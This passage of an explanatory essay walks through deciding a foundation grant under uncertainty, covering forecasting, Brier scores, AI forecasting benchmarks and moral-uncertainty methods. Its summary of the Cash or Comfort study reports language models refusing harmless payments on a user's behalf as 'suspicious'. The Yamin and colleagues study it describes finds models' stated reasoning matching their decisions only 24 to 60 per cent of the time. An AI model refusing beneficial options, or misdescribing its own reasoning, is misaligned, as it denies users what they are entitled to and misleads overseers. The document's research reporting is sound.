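Some psychologists go further and conclude that people often have no existing preference and construct one when asked. The classic evidence comes from experiments in the early 1970s by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who offered people one bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price.

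The same could happen to the director. A choice between a sure thing and a gamble makes her think about failure, while a question about how much good a successful campaign would do makes her think about hens. A system like GUIDE combines both kinds of answer into one estimate, which makes sense only if they reflect the same preference. If they don't, her result depends partly on which kind of question the assistant asked more often.

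Li and colleagues looked for an effect of this kind and found none. People questioned by GPT-4 judged the test cases much like people who had written a paragraph about their preferences. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study compared groups, so individuals could have moved in opposite directions without changing the totals. Writing about one's preferences may also shape them.

One reply accepts much of the constructive view but relies on reflective equilibrium, a method named by the philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with general principles and judgements about particular cases. Where they conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and continues until they fit together. The director might hold that money should go wherever it does the most good, and also that it would be wrong to spend donations for human health on hens. She could give up the judgement, or limit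 the principle to money that came without conditions. Either way, the questions helped to form her final view, but she has tested it and can give reasons for it. On this account, an assistant should aim for a preference she would still endorse after thinking it through, even if it differs from the one she started with.

This changes how an assistant should treat a reversal. The updating rule in the worked example assumes a fixed preference, so a yes and a no leave the two profiles at even odds, whichever came first. If the director said no because she had just realised how badly a failed campaign would hurt the foundation, the later answer should count for more. The assistant can show her both answers and ask what changed. Giving a reason suggests that she has learned something, while having none suggests that the choice was close. The people in Boerstler and colleagues' study got no new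 information about the patients between sessions, so much of their switching was probably wavering. The four who changed their minds in the interviews were explaining their reasons aloud at the time, which looks more like reflection.

A person using reflective equilibrium may be able to reach several consistent sets of views, and which one she reaches can depend on the examples she meets first. This weakness matters more when a machine picks the examples. Ten vivid stories about caged hens would probably lead the director to different views than ten about sick children. To guard against this, she can ask the assistant for the cases that count most strongly against her current view, and return to the important questions on another day. The reflective coach that Forethought sketched would have the same power over its users' views, since it chooses when to object.

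### When the assistant does not ask

An assistant that skips these questions has to supply its own answers. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) measured such answers for everyday inconvenience. The researchers told six language models to decide on a user's behalf whether to accept money for waiting longer for an appointment, walking to another location, waiting for food while hungry, or taking a painful but harmless electric shock. They varied the payment to find the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

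The price of an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.3 and Gemini would commit the user to waits of up to five hours for about €1. Mixtral refused €1,000 for a ten-kilometre walk. Most of the models also rejected payment in at least one scenario even when it involved no inconvenience. When the researchers asked why, the models often replied that such an offer was suspicious.

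The prices also changed with details that have little to do with what an hour is worth. When the request was written in the first person, as if from the user, GPT-4o's price for the hour fell from €5.32 to €2.49 and Gemini's rose from €0.20 to €1.19. Claude's price was €11.09 in English and €29.99 in Dutch. Llama's was €0.96 in English, but in Chinese it rejected every offer below €1,000. Step-by-step reasoning made the models less likely to refuse free money, but it also changed their prices. Mixtral's, for example, fell from €7.95 to €0.55.

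These models are now old, and newer ones may be steadier, but a steady price still wouldn't be the user's price. People differ in what an hour is worth to them, and the same person may value it differently on a free afternoon and on the way to collect a child. The instructions in the main test allowed only "Yes" or "No", so the study can't show whether the models would have asked about this if they could. Cedro and colleagues suggest short follow-up questions as one remedy. A single question about what an hour of waiting is worth would have replaced the model's guess with the user's own figure. The director's assistant also has to guess if she never mentions how she feels about risk. It picks the hens if it values success at 500 units, and the health programme if it values success at 250.

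## Putting probabilities on uncertain outcomes

So far the director has used 0.3 as the chance that the hen campaign succeeds, without defining success. Persuading one small grocer would count as success in some sense. If she asks an assistant "Will the campaign work?", it has to guess which result she means, and nobody can check the answer afterwards.

### Writing a question that has an answer

A forecaster needs resolution criteria, which specify the event, the deadline and the source for checking whether the event happened. The director might ask, "By 31 December 2028, will at least three of the country's five largest supermarket chains have stopped selling eggs from caged hens, according to their own published reports?" Her board can disagree about the probability and still agree on how to look up the answer.

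A question precise enough to forecast may differ slightly from the one a decision-maker cares about. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander tried out a forecasting system from the company FutureSearch. He wanted to know whether a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections would succeed, and to make that checkable he asked whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After five minutes the system put the chance at 7 per cent. Its reasons included the 200 or more viruses that cause colds, the time clinical trials take and people's likely reluctance to keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness. It also noted that the United States does not routinely count colds, so a real halving might be impossible to prove. The estimate is therefore low partly because of missing records, and a donor who would be happy with a quarter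 fewer colds needs a separate forecast.

Writing good forecasting questions by hand is slow. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system to automate it, described in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The system started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. For each text, a language model with web access drafted up to seven rough questions, and a second agent added resolution criteria. Other agents removed questions that were poor, ambiguous or hard to resolve automatically. After duplicates were also removed, 1,499 of the 14,073 questions remained. Some months later, three agents looked up each answer online, and a fourth joined in when they disagreed.

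An expert who checked 100 of the questions by hand found four mistakes in the results. Nobody could establish an answer to three of the 100, which suggests a rate of about 4 per cent, compared with a historical rate of about 8 per cent at Metaculus, a large forecasting platform where people write the questions. Other experts accepted 75 per cent of a sample, found 17 per cent trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8 per cent as flawed. Bosse and colleagues wanted questions for testing AI systems and treated relevance to a decision as secondary, so the director would have to check relevance herself.

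The agents had most trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, such as a supermarket quietly dropping its promise about eggs. Nobody would have reported such an event, so a lack of news proves little.

### Getting from the question to a number

The usual starting point is a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. If 5 of 20 earlier campaigns met a similar target, the director starts at 0.25 and adjusts for whatever makes this one unusual. The estimate depends heavily on which campaigns she counts as similar.

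Bosse and colleagues came across a useful base rate, which is that large institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within three months of announcing it. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own forecasting bots encourages the same caution. It requires the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes and one scenario for each answer, and it includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports a survey of people who entered bots in an autumn 2025 tournament. Among the top 15 prize winners, 40 per cent said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7 per cent of the lower half. The winners may also have been more careful in other ways.

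The assistant can also break the event into parts. Suppose the campaign succeeds only if the chains agree to talk, then commit to a date, then keep their promise:

p(success) = p(talk) × p(commit, if they talk) × p(keep it, if they commit) = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.3

Each probability after the first is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps did. Chains that agree to talk are probably sympathetic already, so using the chance that an average chain commits would make the product too low. The product is also too low if there is another route to success, such as a law against cages.

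A range is better than a single figure for forecasting a quantity, such as how many hens would leave their cages. If the director gives an 80 per cent range of 1 to 4 million, she expects ranges like this one to contain the true number four times out of five. She might also give a range for a probability, such as 0.2 to 0.4, to show how much her estimate could change with further research. If she finds 0.2 and 0.4 equally plausible, the campaign's expected value is the same as if she were sure the probability was 0.3, but she has more reason to investigate before she chooses.

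### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a probability of 0.3 happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill. Among Bosse and colleagues' questions, 29 per cent had the answer yes, so someone who said 0.29 every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

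The Brier score also rewards a forecaster for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a single event it is

Brier = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average it over many events, and lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. A forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

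Suppose the director thinks again and gives the campaign a 0.2 chance, while the assistant says 0.4.

| Forecast | Brier score if the campaign succeeds | Brier score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Director: 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Assistant: 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The assistant gets the better score if the campaign succeeds and the director does if it fails, but neither result would show who forecasts better. If campaigns like this one succeed 20 per cent of the time, the director's forecast is exactly right, yet the assistant beats her one time in five. Her score is better by 0.12 when a campaign fails and worse by 0.28 when one succeeds, so her average advantage is 0.04 per event. Her expected advantage would reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling skill from luck, after about 64 independent events like this.

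With enough events, an analyst can split the average Brier score into three terms:

Brier = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty depends only on the share of events that happen, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. Answering 0.29 to every one of Bosse and colleagues' questions would have scored about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model they tested, scored 0.134. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but scored worse overall, 0.155 against 0.149, because its refinement was lower.

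All the models leaned towards yes, with average forecasts between 0.37 and 0.42. Developers correct such biases by fitting a curve to a system's past forecasts and using it to adjust new ones. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, this improved the Brier scores of Metaculus bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The evidence that breaking questions into parts helps is weaker. When Bosse and colleagues added three to five subquestions to each of 500 questions, Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the margins of error overlap, and the research on the subquestions took place two days later.

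### Combining two forecasts

The arithmetic mean of the director's 0.2 and the assistant's 0.4 is 0.3, which is again her working number. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are *p* / (1 − *p*), so hers are 0.25 and the assistant's are 0.667. The square root of their product is 0.408, and converting that back to a probability gives 0.408 / 1.408 = 0.29.

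The two methods disagree more when one forecast is extreme. For forecasts of 0.01 and 0.5, the average is 0.255 and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.09. The geometric method gives more weight to a forecaster who is nearly certain, which helps if she has good grounds for her confidence but is dangerous if she has misread the question.

Pooling works because errors partly cancel. If campaigns like this one succeed 30 per cent of the time, the director and the assistant would each average a Brier score of 0.22, and a forecast of 0.3 would average 0.21. Adding forecasters helps only up to a point. In a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026, pools of two to ten of the best bots did somewhat better than the top bot alone, though the difference may be noise. Much larger pools, which included weaker bots, did clearly worse.

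Averaging also loses the reasons behind the estimates. If the director said 0.2 because she has heard that the campaign's leader is about to resign, she should tell the assistant and ask for a new estimate before combining it with her own.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best-known comparison between AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets and generates the other half from data such as share prices. It measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accuracy. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

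AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranks above them on questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, which more often call for judgement about one-off events. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. It plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

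Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. When ForecastBench gave GPT-4.5, an older model, the current prices, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

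*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, followed up the suspicion about copying. Of 527 sets of forecasts, including the superforecasters', 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating it. ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the price. On a scale where 100 is perfect and always saying 50 per cent scores 50, these models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9. The basic models had no access to news, so a system that can search should do better, but the result is still a warning to the director, because there is no market price for her hen campaign.

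Metaculus tests its bots live and hides the human forecasts from them. In spring 2026, it compared a team of the best bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots averaged −1.25 on a scale where zero means equal performance, with a 95 per cent interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They had averaged −20.03 in the previous comparison, in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

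On 5 September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the cup covers only four months.

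On short-term questions about public events, the best AI systems are about as accurate as very good human forecasters. According to the same article, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week's work, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The human forecast would cost the director a tenth of her grant. However, her question runs for two years and depends on people who seldom make the news, so she can't assume that the AI systems would do as well on it. An ordinary chatbot also lacks the search and pooling routines that produced the top results.

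### People forecasting with an assistant

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an early trial of AI-assisted forecasting in 2024, with 991 people. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that participants forecast 24 to 28 per cent more accurately when they had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo.

Language models have become better forecasters since the trial. In 2024, the typical member of the public ranked above every language model on ForecastBench, but a year later had fallen to 22nd place. The trial showed that a model could improve people's forecasts. A user whose assistant forecasts better than she does also needs to know whether adjusting its probabilities makes them more or less accurate, and the trial can't establish that because it used a much weaker model.

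Recent evidence on that point comes mostly from practitioners. Good Judgment keeps people involved in all its client work and says that language models have not matched its superforecasters there, though it admits the sample is small. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats his firm's system like another professional forecaster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, leaves open how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. These are opinions from people with products to sell, not measurements. The safest argument for involving the director is that she can find out things that are not online, such as the leader's plan to resign.

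### Whether a model's choices fit its probabilities

An assistant may give a reasonable probability and then recommend something that doesn't follow from it. Suppose that missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected harm of calling the patient healthy is 4*p* and the expected harm of calling the patient ill is 1 − *p*, so "ill" is the better diagnosis whenever *p* is above 0.2. If a model puts the probability at 0.3 and calls the patient healthy, either its recommendation is inconsistent with its probability or it weighted the two errors differently.

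To separate these explanations, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of an illness and, in a separate prompt, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers then worked out which penalties for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals best explained each model's decisions, and counted how often the decisions fitted those penalties and the stated probabilities. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children.

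| Model | Decisions that fit, ordinary prompt | Decisions that fit, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 75% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 85% |

These figures favour the models, because the researchers chose the costs to fit the decisions. Putting the probability in the prompt made the decisions more consistent, but it also raised the implied cost of deferring. The models' own accounts of how they weighed the errors matched only 24 to 60 per cent of their decisions. When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the models often adjusted too little or too much, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

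Newer models may do better, but the director would still be wise to take only the probability from the assistant and combine it with her own values in a spreadsheet.

The study doesn't test whether the probabilities are consistent with the rules of probability. She can check one rule herself by asking for the chance of success in one conversation and the chance of failure in another. If the answers are 0.4 and 0.7, at least one is wrong, because they should add up to 1.

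### False precision and anchoring

The second decimal in 0.29 does no harm in the director's case, though it can make the figure look more exact than the guesses behind it. If animals count, the campaign is worth 145 units at 0.29 and 150 at 0.3, both more than the health programme's 100. Words could easily have misled her more than the extra decimal. She and the assistant might both have said "a reasonable chance", even though her estimate was 0.2 and the assistant's was 0.4. At 0.2 the campaign is worth the same as the health programme, and at 0.4 it is worth twice as much.

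That reply works less well for distant events. The 7 per cent for colds in 2040 looks just as solid as a forecast of next month's inflation, but nobody has been able to score AI systems on 14-year forecasts. An assistant should therefore give its record on similar questions next to the number, or say that it has none.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. If the director saw the assistant's 0.4 before forming her own view, she might say 0.35. The average would then be 0.375, and the two forecasts would appear to agree independently even though hers was mostly based on the assistant's. She can avoid this by writing down her own estimate of 0.2 first.

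Moving towards someone else's probability estimate is sensible if that estimate is good. Superforecasters on ForecastBench moved towards market prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Most entrants would have scored better by copying the price exactly. But an assistant's estimate may lack the public record that a market price has, so it matters how people respond to advice that turns out to be wrong.

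### Forecasting the effects of a choice

Most of the tests above use questions about whether something will happen. The director needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if she funds the campaign. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement.

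Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead her. Foundations tend to fund campaigns that already look promising, so funded campaigns may succeed more often than others even if the money makes no difference. She needs a causal forecast, which compares the same campaign with and without her grant. Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two cases happens. If she funds the health programme, nobody will learn what the hen campaign would have done with the money.

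One response is to have the assistant forecast both cases together. FutureSearch's product guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, says this keeps the two forecasts consistent, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Another is to include background facts that might explain both the grant and the success, such as how well known the campaign already is. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but manageable for a machine. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing, though the results may not transfer to supermarkets.

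The director can ask for the campaign's probability of success both with and without her grant. By using 0.3, she assumes that the campaign has no chance without her. If it had a 0.15 chance anyway, her grant would add only 0.15, worth 0.15 × 500 = 75 units, and the health programme would be worth more even if animals count. She would have to ask the same about the health programme, which might find another donor.

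## Giving weight to rival moral theories

Even a forecaster who knew the hen campaign's exact chance of success couldn't tell the director which grant to make. The director's decision tree favours the campaign if animals count morally and the health programme if only people do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the title phrase to mean doubt about a moral question that would remain even if someone knew all the relevant facts. In one of their examples, Alice can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the nets would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers.

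They call the strength of the reasons for an option, according to a moral theory, its choiceworthiness. The director is considering two theories, and her tree supplies the figures:

| | Animals count (credence 0.6) | Only people count (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 100 | 100 |
| Hen campaign | 150 | 0 |

The 150 already includes the 0.3 chance of success.

### Three methods, three different grants

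The simplest method, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory one finds most likely. The director's favourite is that animals count, so she compares 150 with 100 and gives all the money to the campaign. She never has to weigh one theory against another. But her 0.4 credence in the other theory doesn't affect her choice, and it wouldn't even if the campaign were a disaster according to that theory.

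MacAskill and colleagues defend a second method, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For an option *a*,

EC(*a*) = Σ C(*T*) × CW(*T*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the theories *T*, C(*T*) is the person's credence in a theory and CW(*T*, *a*) is the option's choiceworthiness on that theory. For the director:

- Health programme: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100
- Hen campaign: 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 0 = 90

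The health programme wins, although she thinks it is probably the worse choice. She gives up 50 units if she funds it and animals count, but 100 if she funds the campaign and only people count.

The main argument for this method is an analogy with factual uncertainty. Someone who speeds round a blind corner will probably hit nobody, but she shouldn't do it, because saving a little time doesn't justify risking a serious injury. MacAskill and colleagues see no good reason to treat a risk of serious moral wrong differently. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) is less sure that the formula is neutral, because many moral theories deny that people should always maximise expected value.

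Bostrom's alternative, which he was developing with Toby Ord, is a moral parliament. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. In a parliament of 100, the director would have 60 delegates for the view that animals count and 40 for the view that only people do. In the simplest version, the delegates don't bargain, and each group spends its share of the budget, so the campaign gets $60,000 and the health programme $40,000.

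### How the delegates bargain

A vote without bargaining would give the campaign everything, since 60 delegates always outvote 40. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid this with proportional chances voting. The delegates believe that an option with 40 per cent of the votes has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions. In fact the parliament always carries out the option with the most votes, which the delegates need never discover because they are imaginary. This spares the person from acting on a lottery.

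If the director's delegates expect such a lottery, its expected value is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 100 = 130 units for the animal delegates and 0.4 × 100 = 40 units for the human delegates. Whether they agree to split the money depends on what partial grants achieve, the branch she left empty in her tree.

| What partial grants achieve | Value of a 60/40 split if animals count | Value if only people count |
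|---|---|---|
| Each project achieves results in proportion to its funding | 130 | 40 |
| The same, but the first $40,000 for health achieves 60 units | 150 | 60 |
| The campaign achieves nothing without the full sum | 40 | 40 |

In the first row, nobody gains by agreeing. In the second, all 100 delegates should vote for the split. In the third, the 60 delegates for animals would refuse the split, and dividing the budget in proportion to seats would waste most of the money. An assistant should therefore find out what a partial grant would do before it proposes a compromise.

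Delegates can also trade votes on one decision for votes on another. Bostrom imagines someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism, the theory that people should produce as much total welfare as possible. He suggests this person might give part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. The director's delegates could likewise decide several years of grants at once.

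Newberry and Ord think that a parliament is better than expected choiceworthiness at finding compromises. Suppose one project scores 10 on the first theory and 1 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 5 on both. Whatever the credences, one of the first two projects has an expected choiceworthiness of at least 5.5, so this method never selects the third. The same limit kept some arrangements for the emergency department from ever coming first in a weighted table. But proportional chances voting doesn't guarantee the compromise either. With equal numbers of delegates, each side expects 5.5 from a lottery between the first two projects, so it will accept a certain 5 only if it dislikes risk.

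A moral parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. If three theories have equal credence and rank three projects ABC, BCA and CAB, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The winner then depends on which pair is voted on first. Newberry and Ord note that settling every decision of a lifetime in a single bargain would remove this problem, but nobody could work out the result. They also admit that specifying the best rules for a moral parliament may be about as hard as finding the ideal form of government.

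### Comparing units between theories

Expected choiceworthiness assumes that a unit is worth the same on both theories. Let *k* be the worth of one unit on the view that animals count, measured in units of the view that only people do. The campaign is worth 0.6 × 150*k* = 90*k*, and the health programme is worth 0.6 × 100*k* + 0.4 × 100 = 60*k* + 40. The campaign is therefore worth more if *k* is greater than 4/3. The director's original result assumes that *k* is 1.

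There is a good argument for setting *k* at 1 in her case. MacAskill and colleagues discuss two forms of utilitarianism that agree about human welfare and differ only on whether animals count. They find it natural to suppose that saving a person matters equally on both. For *k* to exceed 4/3, curing a sick person would have to matter over a third more if animals count than if they don't, which is hard to believe. If she thinks the case for counting only people is that humans have a special dignity, *k* might even be below 1, which would favour the health programme further.

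Other pairs of theories are harder to compare. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's happiness, while average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people. The philosopher Brian Hedden tried treating a unit of total happiness as equal to a unit of average happiness. He imagined a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Anyone maximising expected choiceworthiness would have to favour the policy unless they were at least 99.9999999916 per cent sure of the average view. Sceptics conclude that comparisons between theories are usually or always meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people make such comparisons in ordinary speech, for example when someone says they used to think stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong but now think it's outrageous.

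One way round the problem is to give every theory equal influence by rescaling each one so that the gap between its best and worst options is the same size. This can produce strange results, because adding an option the director would never choose can change which grant she makes. Her two grants are 50 units apart if animals count and 100 apart if only people do, so equal gaps make *k* equal to 2 and the campaign wins. If she could also leave the money in the bank for ever, which is worth 0 on both views, the gaps become 150 and 100, *k* falls to 2/3, and the health programme wins.

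When theories have no natural comparison, MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, or spread, of the options' scores across theories. In the director's case, the result of that method flips in the same way. An assistant that uses any such adjustment should show it to her and ask whether helping this patient matters equally on both theories.

### How many theories there are

The verdict of My Favourite Theory can depend on how finely views are divided into theories. Suppose the director's 0.6 covers two views, that animals count because they can suffer (0.35) and that they count because they have rights (0.25). Her likeliest theory is now that only people count, at 0.4, so the money goes to the health programme. Yet both animal views still favour the campaign, and their combined probability is still 0.6.

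Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the method, reply that two views are the same theory if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and colleagues argue that this makes the problem worse, because even slightly different views can disagree in some rare case and so count as separate theories. In their example, Tracy is 98 per cent sure that benefits to worse-off people deserve extra weight but unsure exactly how much. She has 1 per cent credence in each of 98 versions of that view and 2 per cent in utilitarianism, so under the method she would follow utilitarianism.

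A natural repair is to choose the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. Under this method, called My Favourite Option, the director would choose the campaign however she divides the 0.6. Newberry and Ord show how it differs from other methods with the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. She has credence of 0.4 in a view on which only human welfare counts, 0.3 in one that includes pigs but not clams, 0.1 in one that includes both, and 0.2 in a rule against eating pork. If she followed her favourite theory, she would order the pork pie. Under My Favourite Option, she would order linguine with clams, which has a 0.5 chance of being right. Newberry and Ord think that both expected choiceworthiness and a parliament would probably lead her to lentil curry, which has only a 0.3 chance of being right but isn't seriously wrong on any of the four views.

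Splitting a view into versions that agree about the case does not change expected choiceworthiness or the number of seats. But if a budget is divided by seats, the split depends on how much of the doubt counts as moral. The director may have reached 0.6 by multiplying a 0.8 chance that hens can suffer, which is a factual claim, by a 0.75 chance that suffering matters whatever the species. If only the moral doubt gets seats, 75 delegates favour the campaign, because 0.8 × 150 = 120 is still more than 100. The campaign then gets $75,000 instead of $60,000, although its expected choiceworthiness is still 0.75 × 120 = 90.

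### Fanaticism

Under expected choiceworthiness, a theory that someone barely believes can dominate the decision. If the director moved 0.01 of her credence from the view that only people count to one on which a successful campaign would be worth 100,000 units, the campaign's value would become 0.6 × 150 + 0.01 × 0.3 × 100,000 = 390. Of that, 300 would come from a theory she is 99 per cent sure is false. In a parliament, that theory would have one delegate, or $1,000 to spend.

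Theories with infinite stakes cause a worse problem. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99 per cent sure that he should lie, but has 1 per cent credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, so the formula forbids the lie. In practice, he should also have some credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong. The formula would then forbid every option and give him no answer.

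Doug could give such theories no credence, but MacAskill and colleagues think this would be overconfident, because serious philosophers have held them. They reply that uncertainty about facts raises the same problem, for instance when there is a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and that whatever solves the problem for facts should also solve it for moral theories. This reply defends the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty, but it doesn't help Doug decide, and they admit that nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution.

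They also suggest that an absolute prohibition may only rank options, not measure how much worse one is than another. They would then use the Borda rule, which gives each option points according to its place in each theory's ranking, so no theory can have infinite stakes. Newberry and Ord would rely on the parliament's fixed number of seats, and think the circular votes are nearly unavoidable in a method that prevents fanaticism. Whichever method an assistant uses, it can tell the director that 300 of the campaign's 390 units come from a view she hardly believes.

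### What a credence of 0.6 means

If the director says "I'm about 60 per cent on animals", an assistant has to ask what she means. She might think there is a 0.6 chance that animals count at the full rate in her table, or she might be certain that they count, but only at 60 per cent of that rate. Expected choiceworthiness gives the campaign 90 units either way. But on the second reading she has only one theory, and the health programme is better on that theory, so every method gives the programme the full $100,000.

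Even on the first reading, philosophers disagree about what a moral credence is. If moral claims can be true or false, a moral credence is a degree of belief like any other. But some philosophers think moral judgements express attitudes such as approval or blame. They have to distinguish how sure someone is that animals count from how strongly she feels about it, and MacAskill and colleagues find that none of the accounts they examine does this well. The distinction also matters for an assistant, because someone who is very upset about caged hens may sound more certain than she is.

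An assistant can help her find the number by starting with cases, such as whether she would spend ten minutes freeing hens from an overturned lorry if no person gained from it. If she would, that suggests she gives animals some weight, though it doesn't fix a figure. The assistant can then point out that if animals have a 0.6 chance of counting, the risk of doing serious wrong applies to her dinner as well as to her grant. She may change what she eats, or she may realise that she doesn't believe the 0.6.

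Consistency checks are easier to automate. Her credences in the two views should add up to 1, like the chances of success and failure. The assistant can also ask her about animals twice, once when discussing a grant and once when discussing a farming law that would raise her food bill. If her credence drops from 0.6 to 0.2 when she has to pay, the cost has probably affected her answer.

None of the three methods needs an exact credence, and MacAskill and colleagues say that their argument would work with imprecise ones. This matters because people's answers to moral questions vary from day to day, so it's reasonable to suspect that the director makes up a number because someone asked for one. If she can say only that her credence is between 0.5 and 0.65, the campaign's expected choiceworthiness is between 75 and 97.5, and the health programme wins throughout. If her range extends to 0.8,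 the campaign's expected choiceworthiness could be as high as 120, and the method can't settle the grant without more thought from her.

Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the judgement either, because any grant she makes favours one view or the other. The objection is more serious if the assistant supplies the 0.6, because the director is likely to stay close to it and no record of successful forecasts can show that it was a good starting point.

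### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built software for trying out these methods. Users of its Moral Parliament Tool choose worldviews and set how each one treats risk. They also set the weight each one places on different beneficiaries, on present and future people, and on various kinds of good. They then describe each project by its kinds of benefit, its scale and its chance of success. Finally, they give each worldview a number of delegates and choose a rule for dividing the money among the projects.

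The rule for combining delegates' views can affect the result as much as the choice of delegates. Rethink Priorities modelled one parliament on the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. My Favourite Theory favoured projects against global catastrophes, expected choiceworthiness divided the money between shrimp welfare and AI, and a ranked vote gave everything to shrimp welfare. Rules that let each worldview spend its own share, or bargain over the total, spread the money much more widely.

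Clatterbuck (2025), in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, adapts the software to health budgets. Her six worldviews include a utilitarian one, a libertarian one that puts people's own choices first, and a "Rule of Rescue" that gives priority to those in most immediate danger. They consider three sets of invented projects, on infectious disease, maternal care and global health. For infectious disease, with equal numbers of delegates, the rules gave these results:

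| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | A slight majority of the money goes to vaccine projects |
| Maximin, which makes the least satisfied worldview as satisfied as possible | More goes to antiviral drugs |
| Borda or ranked-choice vote for a single project | Vaccine outreach wins |

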